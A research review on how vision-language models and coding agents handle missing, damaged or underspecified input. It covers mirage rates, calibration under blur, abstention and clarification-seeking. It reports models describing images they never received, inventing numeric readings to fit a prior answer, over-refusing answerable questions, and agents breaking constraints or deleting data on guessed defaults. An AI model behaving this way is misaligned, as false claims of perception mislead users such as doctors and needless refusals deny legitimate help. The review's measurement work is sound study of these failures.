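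| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B | 45% | 47% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 7B | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7B | 70% | 50% |
| Aya-Vision | 8B | 68% | 43% |
| InternVL3 | 8B | 71% | 53% |
| InternVL3.5 | 8B | 76% | 56% |
| Idefics3 | 8B | 88% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 11B | 71% | 49% |
| Gemma-3 | 12B | 60% | 50% |
| Pixtral | 12B | 70% | 46% |

Size does not predict the mirage rate among these models, although a range of 7 to 12 billion parameters is too narrow for a good test. Accuracy does not predict it either. InternVL3.5 answered the most questions correctly with the right image but had the second-highest mirage rate, while LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral was the least accurate and had the second-lowest rate.

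Ahmed and colleagues compared a wider range of model sizes within one family, testing three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on the same questions. In the table, the other-domain figures for the two larger models are calculated from the pooled rates.

| Mirage rate | Black image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74% | 38% | 24% | 45% |
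| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49% | 39% | 28% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 30% | 18% | 28% |

A tenfold increase in size halved the mirages on black images but removed only a fifth of those on wrong images from the same domain. The 72B model had a lower mirage rate than the 32B model and answered just as many questions correctly with the right image (61%). Still, the mirage rate fell by only 17 points from 7B to 72B, compared with 25 points between two generations of the same size, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A newer generation can also have a higher mirage rate, as InternVL3.5 did compared with InternVL3.

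The smallest Qwen2.5-VL model abstained on 26% of the black images and about 3% of the correct images. It could tell the two apart to some extent (d′ of about 1.3) but was very reluctant to abstain (c of about 1.3). The mirage rates alone don't show whether the larger models discriminate better or are just less reluctant to abstain.

Ahmed and colleagues also applied the kind of judge that Asadi and colleagues used, which reads only the response. With that judge, the rate fell from 75% at 7B to 62% at 72B. Much of the difference between the judges probably comes from responses that accurately describe the wrong picture without mentioning that it doesn't match the question. Nothing in those responses is made up, but the user still doesn't learn that the wrong file arrived.

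### A wrong image of the right kind

A model can recognise a black image without reading the question. If the question is about an X-ray and the image is an invoice, the model only has to compare the type of image with the type the question is about. If the image is an X-ray but the wrong one, the model has to look for the particular thing the question mentions and conclude that it isn't there.

One question in the test asks which bright white structures form an X. When given a different image from the same domain, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that they were probably the vertebrae. The question implies that an X is present, and the rest of the picture fits. The model produced mirages more often when the wrong image looked more like the right one. It did so on 24% of the least similar third of same-domain images, compared with about 44% of the rest.

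Models cannot detect some of these mismatches. If a model is asked whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs but is given another patient's X-ray, the question still has a definite answer, and without a patient's name or record number, nothing reveals the mix-up. This input is sufficient under a definition that depends only on the input, so a model of any size should answer.

Ahmed and colleagues looked for training pairs in which the wrong image might still be valid and found only 2 likely cases in 3,000. But they compared answers, question wording and image files, so they could have missed a general question that has different answers for two X-rays. Their judge partly compensates by accepting a description of the picture shown. The human annotators also found these cases difficult, disagreeing on 46 of 140 same-domain responses, compared with 13 of 140 responses to black images.

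Black images still produced the highest mirage rates at every size in the Qwen2.5-VL table. This is partly because a model can avoid being scored as having a mirage on a wrong image by describing it, while a black image has nothing to describe. When the judge read only the responses, on a separate sample of 500 questions, the 7B model's mirage rate was highest on same-domain images, at 79%, compared with 73% on black images and 71% on images from other domains. Mirages are also most likely to persist on same-domain images after a model is trained to avoid them.

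### Missing-image tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's own tests show large changes between models in both directions. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which the company removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI classed 87% of responses from o3, its previous reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9% from GPT-5 with reasoning. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, describes the same failure as confident answers about images that did not exist.

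Size probably doesn't explain such a drop. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed, including images, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task, so the test was close to the training. GPT-5 was also among the models with high mirage rates on Phantom-0, which covers many more kinds of picture and counts any response that expresses no doubt as a mirage.

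Four months later the problem was back. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of CharXiv questions without images that two later models attempted to answer:

| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output format | 34% | 89% |
| Lenient output format | 34% | 54% |

The measure differs from the one in the August card, so the 34% for GPT-5.1 doesn't show that it was worse than GPT-5, but the comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is sound. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which GPT-5.2 obeyed instead of reporting the missing image. The rate also rose by 20 points when the format was lenient, so such prompts can't explain the whole increase. Over the same period, deception in ordinary ChatGPT use fell from 7.7% to 1.6% by OpenAI's measure, so a model can become more honest overall while getting worse at reporting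 missing images.

Strict formats also affect models from other companies besides OpenAI. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, an instruction to answer directly raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45% to 90%. Without that instruction, its rate was 55% to 85% on the five collections made up mostly of multiple-choice questions, and 19% to 29% on the other five. The collections also differ in subject, but this is the pattern we would expect if requiring a particular kind of answer makes a model less likely to report a problem with the input.

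Anthropic reports comparable figures for missing material in general, but not for images separately. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls the model the company's most capable up to that time. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, Mythos Preview avoided inventing missing context in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.8% for the previous best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On requests for a tool it didn't have, Mythos Preview scored 84.8%, compared with 61.8% for the previous best, Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest line of models and Sonnet its middle one, so the larger Opus models had not led on either measure.

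Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month as Mythos Preview, scored 91.8% on missing context and 89.5% on missing tools (*Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations*, 2026). It was slightly behind Mythos Preview on missing context and ahead on missing tools.

Progress on related behaviour has also been uneven at OpenAI. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations, and lists this as a main weakness when information may be missing.

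### An honest guess and a claim to have seen something

Guessing from the question is honest if the reply makes clear that no image arrived. When there is no image, a reply such as "The picture shows a brown dog on a red lead" is a mirage, even if the description is correct.

Some questions in image tests can be answered without the image. A medical question may describe a patient's symptoms so fully that a doctor could choose the treatment without looking at the scan. Because the text is sufficient, a model that answers from it has done nothing wrong unless it cites findings from a scan it never received. When models score well without images, the test is a poor measure of vision, but the score isn't evidence that the models are dishonest.

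The harder cases are questions where the text makes an answer likely but not certain. A false claim to have seen something can then mislead a reader even when the answer is right. Suppose a doctor thinks, from the symptoms, that a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia. If a positive reading of the X-ray is nine times as likely with pneumonia as without it, a genuine one raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. A model that reports pneumonia from the same symptoms, without the X-ray, adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 50%. But if its report describes a shadow on the right lung, the doctor will mistake it for evidence from the X-ray and count the symptoms twice.

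A model may score lower on tests when it openly guesses than when it answers as if it had seen the image. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, either with no comment or with a statement that the image had been removed and a request for its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the statement on all three tests. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the statement in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. They suggest that a model acting as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. Another possibility is that the model tries less hard when asked to guess, and testing one model with one wording isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a test that scores only accuracy would reward a model for answering as if it had the image rather than saying that it was guessing.

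The judges in these studies don't quite separate responses that invent visual details from those that don't. The judge that Asadi and colleagues used passes "This is probably kidney tissue" because the answer expresses uncertainty, although it implies that the model saw a slide. The same judge fails a confident answer that rests entirely on the text if the answer doesn't mention the missing image. The image-aware judge would also count such an answer as a mirage if the image were black. A better measure would record separately whether a response acknowledges the missing image and whether it asserts visual details. Without that separation, a larger model that could answer more questions from the text alone might score worse than a smaller one, even if it never invented visual details.

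## What happens to answers and confidence as evidence is removed step by step?

As an image gets blurrier, a model's accuracy should fall, and its confidence should fall by about as much. At some point the model should stop answering and say that the image is unreadable. Tests with a missing or black image cover only this last change. Studies that degrade the image step by step can measure all three, although most have measured only one or two.

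### Answers that never change

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how often blurring an image changes a model's answer at all. They gave three open models questions from twelve standard tests, each with the original image and seven increasingly blurred copies. The blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours in a square that is 3 pixels wide in the mildest copy and 61 in the strongest. The strongest blur hides even the outlines of objects.

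A single match between the answers to the original and a blurred copy may be luck, so they counted an answer as unchanged only if it stayed the same at every level so far. If Aᵢ is the answer at level i and A₁ is the answer to the original image, then

consecutive agreement at level i = 1 if A₁ = A₂ = … = Aᵢ, and 0 otherwise

A model that guessed "yes" or "no" at random for each copy would have a (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%, chance of matching its original answer all seven times. But the measure does not rule out a fixed default, because a model that answers "no" whenever it can't see the evidence will match its original answer every time that answer was "no".

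Averaged over the tests, 32% of answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 29% from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 48% from LLaVA-1.6-7B stayed the same at every level of blur. Comparing only the original and the most blurred copy would have given 49%, 45% and 58%, because some answers changed and later changed back.

About half the answers on RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, never changed as the pictures were blurred. Accuracy on the whole set fell from 93% to 57% at the strongest blur, but 93% of the unchanged answers were right. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can score points on the test with answers that stay the same when detail is lost.

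The second 93% shows how well the models read the original images, because an unchanged answer is right for the blurred copy exactly when it was right for the original. Suppose a model reads clear pictures with 93% accuracy and answers "no" for every picture it can't read, and "no" is right for half the questions. About half of its answers would never change, 93% of those would be right, and its overall accuracy on the blurred copies would fall to 50%. The actual results are close to this. Such a model uses clear images properly but never reports that the blurred ones are unreadable.

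HallusionBench provides better evidence that some answers never depended on the image. It separates questions that need the image from questions where the image only adds to general knowledge. In both Qwen models, the accuracy of unchanged answers fell faster with blur on the questions that need the image. Because these answers were the same at every blur level, their accuracy could fall only if right answers changed more often than wrong ones. We would expect this if many of the unchanged answers came from the model's prior.

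The two Qwen models allow a small comparison within one model family. The masking test covers a quarter, then half, then three quarters of the picture with gray squares.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the original image | 65% | 68% |
| Right at the strongest blur | 37% | 34% |
| Right with no image | 35% | 38% |
| Answer unchanged at every level of blur | 32% | 29% |
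| Answer unchanged at every level of masking | 48% | 53% |

The larger model changed its answers slightly more often under blur and slightly less often under masking. Under blur, which model changed its answers more often also varied from test to test. Neither result is clearly better or worse, because the uncovered parts of a masked picture are still sharp, and if they contain the answer, the model should keep its answer. Zhou and colleagues conclude that size doesn't consistently predict how often answers stay the same, but models with 3 and 7 billion parameters are too close in size to settle the question.

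Consecutive agreement also doesn't distinguish a good change from a bad one. A model that switched from "dog" to "too blurred to tell" would get the same score as one that switched from "dog" to "cat".

### Confidence on damaged but readable images

In *MedQ-Deg*, Liu and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy in 40 vision-language models. They used 24,894 medical questions with images and 18 types of damage, such as motion blur, low-dose CT noise and air bubbles on a microscope slide. Each image appeared in clean, mildly damaged and severely damaged versions. Radiologists had rejected about 8% of the damaged image-question pairs, including those too damaged to answer from. The study therefore tests whether confidence tracks accuracy, not whether models notice that an image is insufficient.

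The researchers asked each question ten times with some randomness in the model's output, and treated consistency as confidence. If pᵢ is the share of the ten answers that chose option i, and there are K options, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

confidence = 1 − H / log K

calibration shift = average confidence − accuracy

On a question with four options, a model that gives the same answer ten times has a confidence of 1. Its confidence is 0.77 if it gives one answer nine times and another once, and 0.5 if it splits its answers equally between two options. A positive calibration shift counts as overconfidence.

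The calibration shift was positive for every model at every level, and it grew as the damage got worse. This is stronger evidence of overconfidence than it first appears, because the measure can make a suitably uncertain model look underconfident. A model that sees nothing and chooses equally often among four options has a confidence of 0 and an accuracy of 25%, which gives a shift of −0.25. If the models had become properly uncertain as the images got worse, their shifts should have fallen towards negative values.

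Confidence may still have fallen somewhat. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 9 percentage points between the clean and the severely damaged images, depending on the model. If a model's accuracy fell by 6 points and its confidence by 4, its calibration shift would rise by 2 points even though its confidence had partly adjusted to the damage. A model can also answer consistently without being confident. One that chooses option A whenever it can't determine the answer has a confidence of 1 by this measure, and MedGemma's identical diagnoses for hundreds of black images show that models can behave this way. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't express doubt in words.

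Less accurate models generally had larger calibration shifts on severely damaged images. Larger models are usually more accurate, so they may be less overconfident. But the comparison mixes models from many developers. The shift is also calculated by subtracting accuracy from confidence, so a less accurate model gets a larger shift unless its confidence is also lower. Liu and colleagues present the shifts in a graph and do not compare model sizes within families.

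Their accuracy figures do allow that comparison. The table gives the smallest and largest model in each of ten families. The last column shows the share of its accuracy above chance that each model kept on severely damaged images. This share is approximate because it assumes that chance is 25%, but the number of answer options varies.

| Family | Sizes | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, severe damage | Ability retained |
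|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 38B → 78B | 69% → 74% | 63% → 69% | 86% → 89% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30B → 235B | 73% → 73% | 66% → 66% | 86% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B → 72B | 47% → 60% | 40% → 53% | 71% → 81% |
| Qwen2-VL | 7B → 72B | 56% → 59% | 51% → 54% | 85% → 85% |
| Gemma 3 | 4B → 27B | 54% → 61% | 47% → 52% | 76% → 76% |
| Show-o2 | 1.5B → 7B | 43% → 56% | 39% → 48% | 79% → 74% |
| Hulu-Med | 7B → 14B | 68% → 70% | 62% → 65% | 86% → 90% |
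| Lingshu | 7B → 32B | 70% → 69% | 61% → 60% | 81% → 81% |
| HealthGPT | 3B → 32B | 57% → 59% | 53% → 54% | 88% → 84% |
| MedGemma | 4B → 27B | 58% → 55% | 54% → 49% | 86% → 81% |

In eight of the ten families, the larger model was more accurate on severely damaged images, but it was usually more accurate on clean ones by a similar amount. The retained share rose with size in three families, fell in three and barely changed in four, so larger models weren't generally more resistant to image damage. A hospital that switched to a larger model from the same family would often get better answers from poor scans, but the quality of the scans would matter about as much as before.

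### Fewer frames from a video

Removing frames from a video takes away evidence without damaging what remains. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model that Google has since replaced, on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model received up to 18 frames from each video, and then only 6.

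When two thirds of the frames were removed, the model's average stated confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.80, a relative drop of 3.3%. In separate runs, Ortiz measured the probability that the model gave to its chosen option, which rose from 0.870 to 0.876. Ortiz concludes from these small changes that the model's confidence doesn't track how much evidence it has.

However, removing two thirds of the frames lowered accuracy only from 76% to 73% in the runs where the model stated its confidence, and from 82% to 81% in the others. Most of the questions evidently remained about as easy as before, so the model had little reason to become less confident. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy grew by only about one percentage point.

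A confidence threshold also worked better than the conclusion suggests. With a threshold of 0.71, the system accepted 64% of answers based on 18 frames and 54% of those based on 6, and about 9% of the accepted answers were wrong in both cases. Abstaining more when frames were missing kept its error rate steady. In one of Ortiz's examples, the model was asked how a brown dog keeps a white dog down. With 18 frames, it correctly answered that the brown dog uses its paws, with a confidence of 1. With 6 frames, it answered wrongly with a confidence of 0.70. Ortiz presents this as overconfidence, but 0.70 is just below the threshold, so the system would have abstained.

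The threshold worked less well for descriptive questions, such as where something is. The system accepted 81 of 100 answers to these questions with both 18 frames and 6, but the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 93% with 18 frames to 86% with 6. For questions about causes, it accepted 57 answers with 18 frames and 40 with 6, and their accuracy rose from 95% to 98%. The samples are small, and the fall for descriptive questions is a difference of about five answers.

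A harder version of the test showed only the first or second half of each video. Accuracy fell from 82% to 77% with the first half and 79% with the second, while the average probability the model gave its chosen option stayed between 0.86 and 0.87. This is better evidence of overconfidence, since a model can't see how a dispute ends if the second half of the video is missing. But Ortiz did not mark which questions depended on the missing half, so the results don't show how often the model should have abstained.

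The model itself almost never declined to answer, although it was prompted to abstain if the visual evidence was insufficient. It gave usable answers to 98.7% of questions with 18 frames and 97.3% with 6. The abstentions that kept the error rate steady came from the threshold Ortiz applied afterwards.

### Abstention on the way to a black image

Hao and Floresca changed each image in steps from clean to black, and gave MedGemma the option to abstain at every step. The table covers only the items MedGemma answered correctly from the clean image. It shows the model's behaviour at their boundary, the point where its rate of confident, correct answers had fallen to that of a fixed guess.

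| Images | Damage | Boundary (step of 14) | Still answered | Answered wrongly | Wrong and confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | Noise | 4 | 65% | 38% | 17% |
| Retinas | Blur | 7 | 16% | 9% | 1% |
| Skin lesions | Noise | 3 | 100% | 64% | 9% |
| Skin lesions | Blur | 5 | 100% | 65% | 17% |
| Medical scans | Noise | 8 | 84% | 17% | 6% |
| Medical scans | Blur | 7 | 87% | 20% | 9% |

Hao and Floresca call every answer at the boundary a mirage, even a correct one. This definition is broader than the one used so far, because the images at that step are damaged but not blank. On the medical scans, MedGemma still answered more than four fifths of the questions at the boundary, and most of those answers were correct. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, but others may have come from what was still visible in the images. MedGemma failed more clearly on the skin lesions,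 where it answered every question at this step and was wrong nearly two times in three.

Low confidence gave some warning of the model's wrong answers at first, but less as the damage got worse. An answer counted as confident if its entropy was below 0.30 nats, which means a probability of about 91% or more when only two answers are in contention. Most of the wrong answers at the boundary were not confident. On blurred skin lesions, about 26% of the wrong answers at the boundary were confident, compared with 79% over the whole range from the boundary to the last step before the black image. The model became less sure as it lost evidence, then more sure when hardly any was left. This could happen if its output settles on a default answer, which requires no evidence from the image.

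Abstention did not always increase with damage either. On retinas with added noise, it rose from 35% at step 4 to 77% at step 7, 89% at step 10 and 100% on the black image. But on blurred medical scans, it rose from 13% at step 7 to 43% at step 10, then fell to 12% on the black image, which a person would find the easiest to reject. A model that does well on blank images may therefore not do well on badly damaged ones, or the reverse. On skin lesions, the model abstained in only 35 of 9,688 responses to damaged images.

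The order of the answer options explains part of the wide range between collections. Reversing the options raised the share of blurred retinal images that MedGemma still answered at the original boundary from 16% to 83%, while putting the option to abstain in the middle lowered it to 9%. The 16% therefore applies only to the original layout. The study tested only MedGemma, so it provides no evidence about the effect of model size.

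### Corrupted and unreadable text

Damage to the question can leave a model as poorly informed as damage to the image. Hao and Floresca also replaced random characters in questions about medical scans while keeping the images clean. MedGemma had answered all of these questions correctly before the changes. Its accuracy fell to 44% at a replacement rate of 50%, and was 53% at a rate of 75%. Both figures are close to guessing, since these were yes-or-no questions. The model still abstained on at most 13% of questions under any type of text damage, and mostly gave wrong answers instead of reporting that it couldn't read the question.

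Models can also invent readings of text and numbers they can no longer make out. In one item from Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to read values from an image and calculate their difference. As the blur increased, the model reported different values, but their difference was always the same and correct. The model had apparently kept its earlier conclusion and supplied numbers to fit. A user who checked only the final answer would see no problem and might copy the invented values into a spreadsheet.

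In another item, the same model answered at every level of blur that the cows in a picture were eating hay. The correct answer was grain. As the blur increased, its explanations shifted from describing the picture to citing the general fact that cows eat hay. That shift gives a reader some warning that the answer was inferred from general knowledge, although the model didn't state that the picture was unreadable.

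These are single examples, so they show that models can invent a reading to support an answer, but not how often they do it or whether larger models do it more.

### Flaws of increasing severity in a written context

Legible text can also fail to support an answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro et al., 2025) started with questions that the accompanying documents answered, then had language models rewrite them to introduce one of six flaws: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, or a request for an opinion or prediction that facts can't settle.

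Each flaw had three intensities. At low intensity, a competent reader could resolve the problem and should still answer, so this level measures false abstention. At medium and high intensity, the reader should refuse. For example, a low-intensity version of the prednisone question might give the dog's weight as twice that of a 10 kg terrier, while a medium-intensity version might leave out the weight.

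Models refused more often as the intensity of the flaw rose, at least when each question came with a single passage, but many had a poorly placed threshold for refusing. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Its signal detection sensitivity (d′) was at most about 1.5 and its bias (c) was about −1.0, so it could tell sound inputs from flawed ones fairly well but was far too ready to refuse. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to make more false ones (r = −0.78), as we would expect if they differ mainly in their thresholds.

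A refusal counted as correct only if the model also named the right kind of flaw. Claude 4 Sonnet did best on questions with a single passage, at 73%, but scored only 36% on questions with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 47%. Models often labelled other flaws as missing information, so they may have noticed that something was wrong without identifying it. When Muhamed and colleagues asked the models how confident they were, the models gave the maximum value for more than 73% of their responses, although their accuracy was between 40% and 69%.

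The paper's results for individual model families are more favourable to scale than its summary, which states that scale does not improve performance. The share of correct refusals rose steadily from 5% to 19% between the 1- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, and roughly tripled between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Qwen 1.5 was the only family in which it stayed low throughout, below 17% at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

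The larger models may have made these gains without noticing more flaws. The prompt asked for a specific code for each kind of flaw, so a larger model could score higher by following the instructions more closely or naming the flaw more accurately. Llama's accuracy on questions it should have answered also fell slightly with size, so some of its gain may come from refusing more readily. Either explanation would fit the almost flat abstention rates that Kirichenko and colleagues found for the same two sizes of Llama in AbstentionBench, where a model could abstain in any words. All three families date from 2024, and even their best scores were far below those of the leading models of 2025.

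### Size and severity together

None of these five studies reports how abstention changes with size and severity together, on both sufficient and insufficient inputs.

| Study | Levels of evidence | Sizes compared within a family | Abstention measured | Includes insufficient inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (*MedQ-Deg*) | 3 | Ten families, up to 235B | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8 | 3B and 7B | No | Yes |
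| Hao and Floresca | 15 | None | Yes | Yes |
| Ortiz | 2 numbers of frames | None | Yes | For some questions |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 3 | Three families, up to 72B | Yes | Yes |

*RefusalBench* comes closest because it includes both inputs that models should answer and inputs they should refuse, and it tests several sizes of model from each of three families. But its main comparison of sizes combines the intensities and counts a refusal only if it gives the correct code. Counting all refusals at each intensity, whatever their code, would show whether larger models are better at telling flawed inputs from sound ones or only refuse more often.

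For images, *MedQ-Deg* has the best range of model sizes. Liu and colleagues asked every question ten times, so their data could already show whether confidence falls faster in the larger models of a family as the images become more damaged. The test lacks insufficient inputs, but the images that the radiologists rejected as too damaged could be used for this.

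## Do more capable agents stop and ask when a task is underspecified?

A model that only answers questions must guess or abstain when its input is insufficient. An agent has more options. If a developer asks it to fix "the failing test" without saying which, the agent can run all the tests to see which one fails, ask the developer, or assume the developer means the most recently edited test and start changing code. Running the tests takes time, asking takes the developer's attention, and changes based on a wrong assumption may be hard to undo.

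In the studies so far, more capable agents do not consistently ask more often, and the software around the model can matter as much as the model. More capable agents should be better at both finding missing information and guessing it, so a low rate of asking doesn't show whether an agent is skilful or careless.

### When to infer a default and when to ask

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent, "The orders table has duplicate rows. Remove them." The request doesn't say which copy of each order to keep. A weaker agent might stop and ask, or keep whichever copy comes first. A stronger agent searches the project, finds four earlier clean-up scripts that all keep the newest copy, and does the same. The table is in a test database of made-up orders, and the newest copy is the one the developer wanted, so asking would have wasted the developer's time.

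Now suppose the table holds real customers' orders. A faulty import the night before created the duplicates and left the delivery address blank in every new copy. The agent finds the same four scripts, makes the same inference and deletes the older copies, which were the only ones with addresses.

Let p be the probability that the inferred default is right, L the cost of acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of a question. If the reply would settle the matter, asking is cheaper when

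(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a question takes 2 minutes of the developer's time and the scripts justify 95% confidence. In the test database, reloading the data after a mistake takes 5 minutes, so acting without asking loses 0.25 minutes on average, and the agent should go ahead. It should go ahead even at 70% confidence, where the average loss is 1.5 minutes. With the real orders, a mistake might lose two working days, or 960 minutes. Acting at 95% confidence then loses 48 minutes on average, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.8% sure.

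The agent could also compare the copies before deleting any, which would reveal the blank addresses, or move the unwanted rows to a spare table so the developer could restore them. An agent that is good at checking can skip many questions that an agent that is only good at guessing should still ask.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines whether agents take the stakes into account, using 69 families of server-administration tasks based on real incidents. It varies how clear the intent is, how clearly the instruction identifies its target, and how far the effects of a mistake could spread. In five widely used set-ups, including versions of Claude Code and Codex, agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear. Cues about how far the effects could spread made little difference. In terms of the inequality, the agents gave too little weight to L.

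### Missing goals, context and constraints

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of missing information in 48 computer tasks, such as merging data, scheduling meetings and setting folder permissions. Each task has a complete version and six underspecified versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing.

In one task, the complete instructions tell the agent to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous-goal version asks for a "suitable summary" of the file, and the missing-goal version gives only the file's location. In a scheduling task, the complete instructions forbid opening certain protected records. The ambiguous-constraints version forbids only clearly secret material, and its tool descriptions present the records as useful for the final submission. The missing-constraints version drops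 the ban and invites the agent to use any such material that seems helpful.

The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent by giving it instructions and carrying out its tool calls. Each combination attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and obeyed all the constraints in the complete version, including any it had not seen. When an agent asked a question, nobody replied.

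| What was unclear | Asked | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated gain in completion from replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77% | 99% | 77% | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 13% | 26% | 94% | 25% | 7 points |
| Goal, missing | 32% | 14% | 93% | 13% | 24 points |
| Context, ambiguous | 12% | 30% | 92% | 28% | 6 points |
| Context, missing | 16% | 21% | 92% | 19% | 10 points |
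| Constraints, ambiguous | 6% | 72% | 47% | 34% | 1 point |
| Constraints, missing | 5% | 78% | 5% | 0% | 1 point |

Agents asked most often when they had no goal, but even then they asked in fewer than a third of runs. When context was unclear, they used the most computation, probably because they searched through and compared possible sources. When constraints were unclear, they rarely asked, and they finished the job about as often as with complete instructions.

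The zero success rate when constraints are missing is weak evidence that agents fail to notice a gap. Nothing in the scheduling request shows that the records are off limits, and the request encourages the agent to use them. The request is sufficient judged by the input alone, like a question about an X-ray that arrives with another patient's X-ray. The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because it still includes a warning against secret material. Agents asked in 6% of runs of that version and broke a constraint in 53%.

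To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which the agent asked a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. Completion rose by about 15 points on average for the two kinds of unclear goal, 8 for context and 1 for constraints. The estimate is generous because it assumes that the user supplies everything missing and ignores any rule the agent broke before asking. But it includes only the questions agents asked, which covered 37% of the failures that complete instructions could have prevented when the goal was missing, 13% when it was ambiguous and 4% when constraints were missing.

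An agent may leave a task unfinished without having decided to wait for information. When GLM-5.3 ran in the Codex harness on tasks with missing goals, it obeyed the constraints but failed to complete the task in 112 of 141 runs. It asked for clarification in 55 of those 112 runs and not in the other 57.

### The same model in different harnesses

AM-Bench includes two pairs of models, each pair from the same family. The table shows the share of underspecified runs in which the agent asked. Pro and Sol are the higher tiers, although tier names are only a rough guide to size.

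| | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 12.6% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 8.9% | 13.4% | 47.3% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.2% | 4.6% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.1% | 9.6% | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11.7% | 10.4% | 32.1% | 5.9% |

Sol asked more often than Luna in every harness, though only barely in NullClaw. DeepSeek Pro asked more often than Flash in two harnesses and less often in the other two, so testing that pair in a single harness could have produced either result.

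NullClaw accounts for nearly all of the variation between harnesses in how often agents asked. Its agents asked in 27% of underspecified runs, 17 points more than the average for the other harnesses. They also asked more often on complete tasks, by about 6 points, so some of the extra questions were unnecessary. When NullClaw is excluded, the choice of model affected the rate of asking more than the choice of harness did.

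Averaged over the harnesses, the two models that succeeded most often with complete instructions, Sol and Luna, succeeded least often with underspecified ones. Sol's success rate fell from 84% to 17%, and Luna's from 82% to 14%. DeepSeek Flash's fell from 82% to 25%. Flash also did better than DeepSeek Pro on both kinds of task, partly because it was faster. A five-minute limit left 17.5% of Pro's underspecified runs unfinished, compared with 0.3% of Flash's.

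### Asking too much and asking too little

A low rate of asking is a fault only if the missing information matters and the agent can't find it. *LHAW* tests this by having a language model delete one or two pieces of a complete instruction, then having agents attempt the shortened task several times. The task counts as critical if every attempt fails, divergent if the attempts end differently, and benign if agents reliably infer what is missing. The researchers discard shortened tasks that are different but still complete. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" might become "Find all users", which needs no clarification.

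The final set has 285 tasks from three sources. Agents can question a simulated user, which is given the deleted pieces and answers only questions about them. The table shows how often each model asked. The figures in brackets show the increase, in percentage points, in the share of tasks the model solved in at least one of three attempts when it could ask.

| | Tool use | Office work | Code repair |
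|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% (+32) | 87% (+7) | 81% (+22) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% (+31) | 48% (+7) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% (+32) | 79% (+6) | 11% (0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% (+26) | 18% (+5) | 12% (+4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% (+21) | 32% (+4) | 0% (−1) |

Higher-tier models did not consistently ask more often than lower-tier ones. Gemini 3 Pro asked more often than Flash on tool use and code repair, but less often on office work. Claude Opus asked as often as Sonnet on tool use, but much less often on office work.

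About a third of the code-repair tasks were benign, and the code itself often contains clues about the missing details. Without the option to ask, Sonnet solved 79% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 69%. With that option, GPT-5.2 solved 91%, while Sonnet rarely asked and stayed at 79%. Sonnet was better at inferring missing details, but it probably would have solved more tasks if it had asked more often.

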